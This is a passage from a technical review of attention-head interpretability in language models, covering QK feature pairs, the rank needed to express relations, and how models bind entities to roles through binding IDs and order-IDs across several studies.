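The answer depends on the table's cells for feature pairs that never occur together in ordinary text. If the multiple-choice query feature would match the sentiment key feature as well as it matches its own partner, the table has a low rank, and one pair, "about to use relevant content" with "relevant content", covers it. If each query feature matches only its own partner, the rank grows with the number of cases. Since the multiple-choice and sentiment features never occur together, someone would have to insert one of them artificially to find out.

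The case also casts some doubt on the estimate that about 90% of GPT-2 small's heads are polysemantic. Krzyzanowski judged each head by whether its ten most prominent output features shared a theme. A head that copies quiz answers, sentiment labels and speakers' names could fail that test even if it follows a single rule.

### The odd one out

A head in Haiku's middle layers comes closest to computing a relation. The tokens that attend most strongly through it and those that receive the most attention are mainly names of places, with some people and teams. But the individual links looked odd. The head attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known as a Net. In sentences that Luger and colleagues wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than to "Modrić", who had played for Real Madrid. It also attended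 from "Europe" to "Zambia", the only non-European country in the list.

The researchers suspected that the head attends to whatever doesn't belong. They generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities and stating that all of them are in one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

They then looked for the rule in the head's queries and keys:

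1. They computed the head's query for each country in the phrase "The country X" and subtracted the average over all countries.
2. They computed its key for each city in the phrase "The city X is well known" and subtracted the average over all cities.
3. They measured the cosine similarity between each country's query and each city's key.

The similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and +0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, the average similarity between a country and its own cities is +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign. The discordance heads that respond to a red banana do something comparable.

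### Why one pair can't express it

The following invented scores show what such a head has to compute:

| Attention from | To "Lyon" | To "Mombasa" | To "Cusco" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| "Kenya" | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| "Peru" | 4 | 4 | 1 |

If a sentence lists four French cities and Mombasa, "France" gives Mombasa about 83% of its attention among the five cities. One feature pair, "place" with "place", can supply the 4 in every cell. The head must then subtract 3 only on the diagonal.

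A single pair can't do this subtraction. It would give each country one number and each city one number, and each cell would be their product. The product for France and Mombasa must be 0, so one of their numbers must be 0. But neither can be, because France and Lyon must give −3, and so must Kenya and Mombasa. The same reasoning shows that every added country needs another dimension. Each feature pair fills in only one country's part of the matrix, so no single pair represents the whole relation.

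Real heads can save dimensions by tolerating small errors off the diagonal. For any square table,

rank ≥ (sum of the diagonal cells)² ÷ (sum of the squares of all cells)

With 50 countries, −0.47 on the diagonal and the other cells typically 0.1 above or below zero, the rank must be at least 16. If the other cells were exactly zero, it would be 50. The spread of 0.1 is an assumption. The reported average of +0.01 is not evidence about the spread, because subtracting the averages in steps 1 and 2 forces it to be close to zero. But Luger and colleagues also describe the individual cells off the diagonal as near zero, which does imply many dimensions.

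Some relations over many items need fewer dimensions. Lee and colleagues found that the order-ID, a signal that marks an entity by its place in the order of mention, takes up at most three dimensions, and that the rank stops growing once there are enough entities. Positions in an order can lie along a curve if slight confusion between neighbours is acceptable, but countries have no obvious arrangement of this kind.

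### From Ivory Coast to Zambia

One of the head's strongest links in ordinary text ran from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The top feature pair in the QK attribution, an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key, raised the score. Taken alone, this pair suggests that the head attends from Ivory Coast to Zambia, which would be a strange thing for a model to learn.

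The text described a trip to Zambia and mentioned only one other country, Ivory Coast. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Attention was 0.10 with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, and the median was 0.27 with the other 51 African countries. The head attends when the countries differ and hardly at all when they match, but the gap between 0.27 and 0.87 shows that something else favours Ivory Coast here.

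An earlier head attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and wrote Zambian features at "a". The later head's keys used those features, so the tokens alone don't show why it attended to "a".

The rule still explains only part of the head, because many of the head's examples in ordinary text fit it poorly. Some have nothing to do with places, and in others all the places come from the same region. Luger and colleagues think they have found one of several mechanisms in the head, which they can't cleanly separate.

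### How many dimensions does a unit need?

Lorsa provides a broader test. Its accuracy dropped sharply when its queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original heads, even though He and colleagues kept the total number of parameters fixed by using more of these smaller QK circuits. If heads were bundles of independent feature pairs, many small circuits should have worked about as well as a few large ones. The researchers conclude only that the result "may suggest" multidimensional QK circuits.

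They are right to be cautious, because a short list can also fail this test if its pairs have to act together. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Mary Sue and a colleague named Mary Jones, and ends with "Aunt Mary". A match on "follows 'Mary'" adds 3 to the score, and a match on "name of aunt/uncle" adds another 3. "Sue" matches both and scores 6, while "Jones" and the first "Mary" match one each and score 3. One head with two dimensions can add the pairs before softmax, which gives "Sue" about 91% of its attention among these three tokens. Two separate heads with one dimension and one pair each would split their attention, one between "Sue" and "Jones" and the other between "Sue" and "Mary", so "Sue" would get only about half.

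Luger and colleagues also doubt that a sum of heads with one-dimensional QK and OV circuits can approximate every real head. They leave open whether most behaviours need between two and six dimensions, a range that researchers have interpreted before, or whether some need nearly all of a head's dimensions. If a head has to match more pairs than it has dimensions, it can mix some of them up, as Franco and colleagues found in their toy model.

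### Priority among keys

Luger and colleagues warned that examining one link at a time can hide how a head prioritizes some keys over others. Suppose a head gives A's keys a scaled score of 8, B's keys 4, and ten other tokens 0. If both A and B are present, A gets 98% of the attention and B about 2%. If A is absent, B gets 85%. Yet the attribution for the link to B is 4 points whether or not A is present.

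The researchers don't know how often heads use such priorities, because they have studied only single links. Friedman and colleagues found such competition in GPT-2 small, where "twitter" drew attention away from "://". Their result shows that one key can suppress the effect of another, but not that the model uses the ranking for anything. Similarly, in the invented table of countries, Mombasa's score of 4 is not unusually high. Mombasa gets the most attention because the French cities score 1, and the attribution for Mombasa leaves out their scores.

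### A complete account of one head

No one has yet described a high-rank head in a way that stays accurate across ordinary text. Luger and colleagues listed this as an open task in May 2026 and thought the answer-selection head might be a candidate. They also suggested trying Lorsa and similar methods on a few early heads that people already understand, to see whether the pieces look right.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has historically focused on fully understanding a model's mechanisms. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring has to rely more on their internal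 activations. The team also investigates specific cases of unwanted behaviour, where a feature pair that explains one failure, like the clash between refusal and harm detection in Haiku's quiz answers, can be useful even if nobody can list the rest of what the head does.

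## Do feature pairs show which token is bound to which role?

A feature pair can help explain a failure even if the rest of the head remains unexplained, but only if it includes the information the head's choice depended on. In the box prompts, that information is the binding between items and boxes (the jam is in box Z and the hat is in box O), which many accurate feature pairs leave out.

### What would have sent the head to the other box?

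An explanation of a head's attention shows binding if it identifies what would have made the head attend to the other token. The two box prompts contain the same words, but the head should attend to "Z" in the original and to "O" in the swapped one. We can test whether an explanation of the head's attention on the original prompt predicts this change.

The pair "asks for a box label" with "box label" doesn't predict the change. The "box label" feature is active at both letters in both prompts, so the pair can't favour either letter. The pair "jam" with "holds the jam" does predict the change, because "holds the jam" is active at "Z" in the original prompt and at "O" in the swapped one.

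An explanation can pass this test and still be wrong. A pair that matches the second object with the second box also predicts the change, so only an experiment on the model can show which of the two pairs the head uses.

Huang and colleagues give a formal version of the same idea for images. They measure how many bits a representation contains about which combinations of features occur, beyond what it contains about which features occur at all:

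binding information beyond the features = information about the object code − information about the feature code

If a prompt mentions a hat, some jam and the boxes O and Z, there are two possible arrangements, so identifying the right one takes one bit of information. With nine objects and nine boxes there are 362,880 arrangements, and identifying the right one takes about 18.5 bits. A pair of general types contains none of this information. In vision models, Huang and colleagues found less than half of the binding information in the vector that summarises a whole image, but nearly all of it in the vectors for the separate patches. If language models are similar, the individual tokens are the place to look for binding.

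Only some earlier results pass the test. In GPT-2 small, the pairs that depend on which side of "and" a name stood on explain why head 9.9 attends more to "Mary" than to "John", but the pair that attracts other heads to names in general doesn't. For the opposite of "large", Draye and colleagues found key features for "large" and "opposite", but their prompt contains only one word to reverse, and the test needs a competing token, such as a second adjective that shouldn't be reversed.

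### An earlier head wrote the answer

The pair "jam" with "holds the jam" faces a serious objection, because the feature "holds the jam" already contains the binding. Some earlier head must have attended from "Z" to "jam" and written the feature at "Z", and the head at the end of the prompt only looks up the result. The explanation therefore seems to move the problem to an earlier layer. In the same way, an earlier head had written the Zambian features that drew one of Haiku's heads to the word "a".

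We can apply the same test to the earlier head in the chain, which attended from "Z" to "jam" rather than to "hat". The pair "box label" with "stored object" fails, because "jam" and "hat" are both stored objects. But "jam" is closer to "Z" and in the same sentence, so a pair that responds to distance or to sentence boundaries would pass. The chain could end there, because word order is part of the prompt and no head had to compute it.

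So following the chain back can in principle answer the objection if every link passes the test, but the link that creates the binding is the hardest to explain. When Kamath and colleagues traced how "Sally" came to carry information about "Aunt", they found a match between first names and titles, but not the positional signal that must select the right title.

The chain may also contain no feature like "holds the jam". *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) compares models trained only on text with models also trained on images, using a task with coloured shapes. In the image-trained models, heads copied the colour into the token for the shape, or used a colour to find a shape marked with it. In the text-only models, one token recorded the position of a matching colour, another recorded the position of a matching shape, and no information about colour passed between them. The colour and shape were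 linked only because the two positions were the same. Tracing this circuit back would lead to two separate searches, and the explanation would have to include the step that compares their results.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt proposed that models bind items in a similarly indirect way, with abstract tags. Their main prompts state that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and ask which city one of them lives in. According to their hypothesis, the model gives both members of the k-th pair the same binding ID, which doesn't depend on who or what they are. The vector at each token is then a sum:

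vector at a person = f_E(person) + b_E(k)

vector at a country = f_A(country) + b_A(k)

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country with Bob's binding ID.

They tested this by editing the tags in LLaMA-30B. They estimated the difference between the tags of the two pairs by averaging over 500 samples, and used it to swap the two countries' tags. The share of answers that fit the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the two people's tags had the same effect. When they swapped both, the errors cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length changed almost nothing.

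The tags don't simply record the tokens' positions. Feng and Steinhardt altered the position encodings so that the two people, or the two countries, appeared to have swapped positions, and the model's answers hardly changed. The tags also carry over between tasks. In prompts with three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, tags estimated from the same task gave 88% accuracy, compared with 80% for tags from a task about fruit, 71% for coloured shapes, and only 47% for short biographies. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model uses a different mechanism.

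If this account is right, the model may not have a pair like "jam" with "holds the jam", at least for such tasks. The decisive pair would be "binding ID 2" at the destination with "binding ID 2" at the source, which passes the test even though neither feature is about jam. An earlier step would have to attach the tag for "jam" to the last token. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that certain attention heads compare the tags, but they didn't examine individual heads.

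### By order, by word or by pointer

Later research described the tag as an order-ID, meaning the model records that the jam came second and then retrieves the second box. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes the suggestion that models answer multiple-choice questions the same way, first finding the right answer's position in the list and then converting that position into a letter.

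Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that order alone explains behaviour only in short lists. They distinguish three mechanisms, which the jam question can illustrate:

- The positional mechanism uses order. The jam belongs to the second group, so the model takes the box from the second group.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word itself, and takes the box from the group that contains "jam".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer. An earlier step has already settled on "Z", and the last token holds a signal that directs attention to "Z".

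The pointer is not redundant, because a token cannot attend to later tokens. If the question is "What is in box Z?", the answer "jam" comes before "Z" in its sentence, so no head can write "in box Z" at "jam", and the lexical mechanism has nothing to match there.

To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts in which each mechanism leads to a different answer. They copied the last token's residual stream vector from one prompt into the other, just before the model retrieves the answer, and recorded the model's answer. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism alone determined the answer for the first and last groups. For middle groups, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups. The lexical mechanism accounted for most of the remaining behaviour if the answer came last in its group, and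 the reflexive mechanism did so if the answer came first.

A simpler explanation of the reflexive result could be that the copied vector already contained the answer. So they repeated the experiment with a counterfactual answer, "cod", that didn't occur in the original prompt. If the vector held a pointer, it would have nothing to point to, so the model shouldn't answer "cod", and it didn't. When they copied the vector one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod".

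They then described the model's predictions as a bell curve centred on the position given by order, plus a sharp peak for each of the other two mechanisms. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, this scored 0.95 for Gemma 2 2B. A sharp peak for order alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. The same mixture of mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

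These experiments show what kind of information selects the answer, but because they change the last token's whole vector, they don't show which directions match in which head.

### Contrastive covariances

Lee and colleagues presented a method for finding these directions at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. It works on the queries and keys themselves. For a chosen feature, such as the order of mention, we collect each query q with two kinds of key: a positive key, for which the feature matches the query, and a negative key, for which it doesn't. Everything else should be the same for both. Then

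C⁺ = the average of q kᵀ over the positive keys

C⁻ = the average of q kᵀ over the negative keys

ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻

Here q kᵀ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of the query times the j-th number of the key. Suppose that queries and keys have only two numbers. One is the order signal, +1 for the first group and −1 for the second. The other is a label signal, which is always 1 because the query always asks for a box label and both keys are box labels. With questions about both groups, the averages are:

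| Entry (query number with key number) | C⁺ | C⁻ | ΔC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order with order | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Order with label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label with order | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label with label | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The label match is equally strong for the right box and the wrong one, so it cancels when the two are compared, leaving only the order signal. The method therefore has a built-in test for binding.

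An SVD of ΔC gives the query and key directions that carry the feature. The feature's rank is the number of singular values needed to cover 99% of ΔC's squared Frobenius norm. Franco and Crovella's SVD of a head's weights gives everything the head can match, and the researcher labels the results afterwards. Here the researcher chooses the label before finding the directions.

Lee and colleagues first checked the method on a task with a known answer. A single attention head receives 16 vectors, each containing two hidden variables and one of ten payloads. A selector vector contains the two variables from one of these vectors, and the head has to find that vector and output its payload. The selector encodes the variables differently, so the head must learn which directions in the selector correspond to which directions in the other vectors.

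The method recovered the rank of both variables as long as the head had enough dimensions for them. When one variable consisted of three plus-or-minus signs, the queries and keys formed the eight corners of a cube along the recovered directions, with matching signs at the same corner. Swapping both variables between the keys of two tokens moved all the attention from one token to the other, while swapping random directions moved much less.

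If the variables together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head represented them in overlapping directions and the recovered ranks were wrong. Even with enough dimensions, the head could treat the components of one variable as separate features, so the variables a researcher names may not match the features the head uses.

### Order and identity in nine heads

Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, with similar experiments on Qwen3-4B. They first studied heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list, such as all the fruits. This task involves no binding, because an apple is a fruit in every prompt. Each of five categories needed only one direction. Exchanging these directions shifted much, but not all, of the attention to a token from another category.

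For binding they wrote 3,000 prompts with nine entity-box pairs each. They kept the heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, where chance would be 11%, and found nine. The query came from the last token and the keys from the box letters. They ran two contrasts:

- For order, the positive key was the box whose place in the list matched that of the queried object, and the negative keys were the other boxes. The objects appeared in a different order in each prompt, and the question was always about the same object. The later tests used objects that hadn't served as the question here.
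- For lexical identity, they copied each prompt and replaced the queried object, for instance "jam" with "pen". The positive key was the jam's box in the original and the negative key was the pen's box in the copy. The box had the same place in both prompts, so only the object differed.

The order-ID usually had rank 2 or 3, and lexical identity had rank 9 or 10. Neither rank seemed to depend on the number of entities. Together they take up at most 13 of the 128 dimensions in a Llama head's queries and keys.

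To test whether the heads use these directions, Lee and colleagues took 1,000 new prompts and swapped the parts of the keys that lie along them between the correct box and a randomly chosen one. Swapping either the order part or the lexical part moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping along random directions of the same rank had a negligible effect.

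This is the most direct demonstration so far that a match between query and key reveals binding. It identifies the information that would make the head attend to another box, and moving that information does make the head attend there. The lexical result also bears on the earlier objection, because nine or ten dimensions at "Z" depend on the object, which means some earlier layer moved information about the jam to "Z". The method doesn't identify the heads that did this or explain why they moved information about the jam rather than another object.

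To see how much of the attention score the two features explain, Lee and colleagues split each query into an order part, a lexical part and a remainder, then multiply each by the keys. The three results add up to the score. They show this for one example prompt and give no average, so the overall unexplained share is unknown. In the example, some of the score remains unexplained, and the lexical part contributes more than the order part, perhaps because it has more dimensions. The split also shows mistakes that the attention pattern could hide, since the order part wrongly favoured box B and the lexical part wrongly favoured box A. If the order and lexical directions overlap, the shared part counts as order, because the order part is removed from the query first.

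The main limitation is that the researcher has to name the feature in advance. Lee and colleagues looked for order and lexical identity because earlier work had described them. They didn't look for the reflexive pointer, so if a head used one, it would appear only as part of the remainder. They would like a version that doesn't need features named in advance, but they expect this to be difficult because features have different ranks, and because two components may both direct attention to the same token, which makes it hard to say what distinguishes them.

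### Moving the binding ID

Bindings also change within real texts. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (June 2026) gave models prompts that described three boxes with an object in each, followed by an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes and a question about one of them. If box R holds the rabbit and box S holds the sock, and their contents are swapped, the right answer for box R is the sock.

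Oh and Demberg found evidence that the model leaves the original bindings in place instead of updating its record of all the boxes as soon as it reads the instruction. It changes the binding ID it is looking for from that of box R to that of box S, then fetches the sock from where the text first mentioned it. Replacing activations at the last token had a much stronger effect than replacing them at the end of the swap instruction, which suggests that the model works out the new binding mainly when it answers.

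In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough to reach 89% accuracy on the task, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of heads. One group of these heads controls where the model reads. When the researchers replaced this group's attention patterns with those from a prompt with a different binding structure, the score of the object at the newly selected position rose by 6.79. Patterns from a prompt with different objects in the same layout raised the score of the new object by only 0.26.

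Oh and Demberg then looked for the binding ID in this group's queries and keys. For each binding ID, they averaged the queries and the keys separately over 100 prompts, so that the object names would average out. The difference between two averages gave a direction for turning one ID into another. If the heads match IDs, changing either the queries or the keys should redirect attention, and changing both should make the two effects cancel. The table gives the change in the log of the attention ratio, where a positive number means a shift towards the tokens with the other ID.

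| Model | Heads in circuit | Circuit accuracy (whole model) | Queries changed | Keys changed | Both changed | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38 of 672 | 89% (100%) | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83 of 768 | 91% (100%) | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 of 672 | 71% (71%) | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 of 1,024 | 84% (99%) | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

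Gemma 2 9B behaves as the hypothesis predicts. Changing its queries switched which binding ID received the most attention in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for random changes. Gemma 3 12B shows the predicted pattern, but the effect is weak. In the Llama models, only changing the keys has an effect, and changing the queries as well doesn't cancel it.

This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' result for Llama 3.1 8B, because their exchanges altered only the keys. But it leaves the query half of the pair unconfirmed in that model. Oh and Demberg point out that their directions assume a simple linear code and may underestimate a binding ID that is spread over several subspaces or changes from layer to layer.

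It is also hard to trace the binding information in this circuit back to its source. The researchers looked for a group of heads that writes this information at the boxes, but in Gemma 2 9B none of these heads survived the final selection. The binding may already have been in the residual stream by then. Their account takes the binding information as given and explains how the model changes what it looks up.

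### When do models learn binding IDs?

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on a simplified binding task. For example, the correct continuation of "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". The experiments used arbitrary tokens in place of these words and paired them differently in every sequence.

Li and Webb averaged the activations at the final token over many sequences that asked about the first pair, and did the same for the second pair. They then replaced one average with the other and measured the flip rate, which is how often the network gave the other pair's attribute. The flip rate was 100% with a varied vocabulary, even for entities that hadn't contributed to the averages, but 23% with only five tokens. It also fell from 100% to 44% when each token appeared in training only as an entity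 or only as an attribute.

So a network can learn to use binding IDs, but it may learn a shortcut instead if the training data allow one. An explanation in terms of matching IDs would then be wrong for many of its answers.

In the transformer, two heads in the first layer retrieve the binding ID, and heads in later layers use it to fetch the attribute. To check what the early heads represent, Li and Webb kept the question the same and reversed the order of the pairs. The heads' outputs grouped by the pair's position rather than its words, as one would expect of an order-ID.

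A network of MLP layers with no attention also had a flip rate of 100%, so the answer changing when we change a binding ID doesn't show that a query matched a key. To show that, we need experiments on the queries and keys themselves, like those on the Gemma and Llama models.

### Would a dictionary find the order-ID?

In all these studies, researchers looked for binding because they expected it. Training a dictionary might in principle reveal binding without anyone looking for it, but no one appears to have reported SAE features that mark entities by order of mention and that attention heads match to retrieve an entity's partner.

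The nearest example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes a large dictionary for Anthropic's older model Claude 3 Sonnet. Some of the dictionary's features are active at a particular place in a list, whether the list consists of numbers, letters or names. They aren't active in the first line of a series of lists, probably because the model can't yet tell that it is reading lists. These features resemble order-IDs, but the only evidence is the texts that activate them, which don't show that any head uses the features for binding.

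*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) found related features by training SAEs on smaller models of simple artificial languages. One feature was active exactly when a sequence needed one more expression to be complete. In a language of nested brackets, another was active wherever more than 11 brackets were open. So SAEs can find counters, although the bracket feature marks a range of counts rather than a single count.

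*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) gives a reason to expect trouble with order-IDs. Many concepts with a natural order or cycle, such as years, temperatures and days of the week, lie along curves in a few dimensions of activation space. An SAE could represent such a curve with a small set of features that are always active together. But in Llama 3.1 8B, SAEs of five designs used many more features than the curve had dimensions. Each feature covered a stretch of the curve and overlapped with others. Among the features for years, some tracked the last digit and others the decade.

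The order-ID looks like a code of this kind. It has two or three dimensions, and neighbouring groups become hard to tell apart in the middle of a long list. Feng and Steinhardt also found that mixtures of two binding IDs often work as binding IDs, and that the model confuses IDs that lie close together. An SAE would probably split this code into features such as "about third to fifth in the list". If four such features were active at the destination and four at the source, the single match "same place in the order" would appear as 16 feature pairs.

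If the reconstruction is good, the sum of those pairs would still give the right score, so the information would survive. But no single pair would contain the rule, and switching off one feature might do little because neighbouring features make up for the loss. Bhalla and colleagues recommend looking for groups of features that tend to be active together or exclude one another. This recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias in one SAE without labels. They call it a workaround, however, because features that respond to several things blur the groups. No one seems to have tried it on binding.

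### Is it enough to know the source token?

One could argue that an explanation doesn't need all this. If we know that a head read from "Z" and copied the letter, we know how the model got its answer and can check that answer against the sentence that contains "Z". Explaining why the query matched the key takes much more work and ends with a question about an earlier head. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also came close to predicting a model's answers without examining the queries or keys of any head.

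I think this view is right for checking one answer the model has already given, but weaker for predicting what the model will do next. In a prompt with two boxes, a head that uses order and a head that uses lexical identity both read from "Z" and copy the same letter. With 20 boxes, the head that uses order will often read from a neighbour of the right box. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that adding irrelevant text between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism, and that with 10,000 added tokens almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Their formula works because it includes the reason for each choice, which we can't infer from the source token and the copied letter.

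Knowing which token a head reads from also explains little when an answer is wrong. When Haiku failed quiz questions from users who seemed to intend harm, the attention patterns showed that its heads often read from the wrong option, but tracing this to a refusal feature required the feature pairs.
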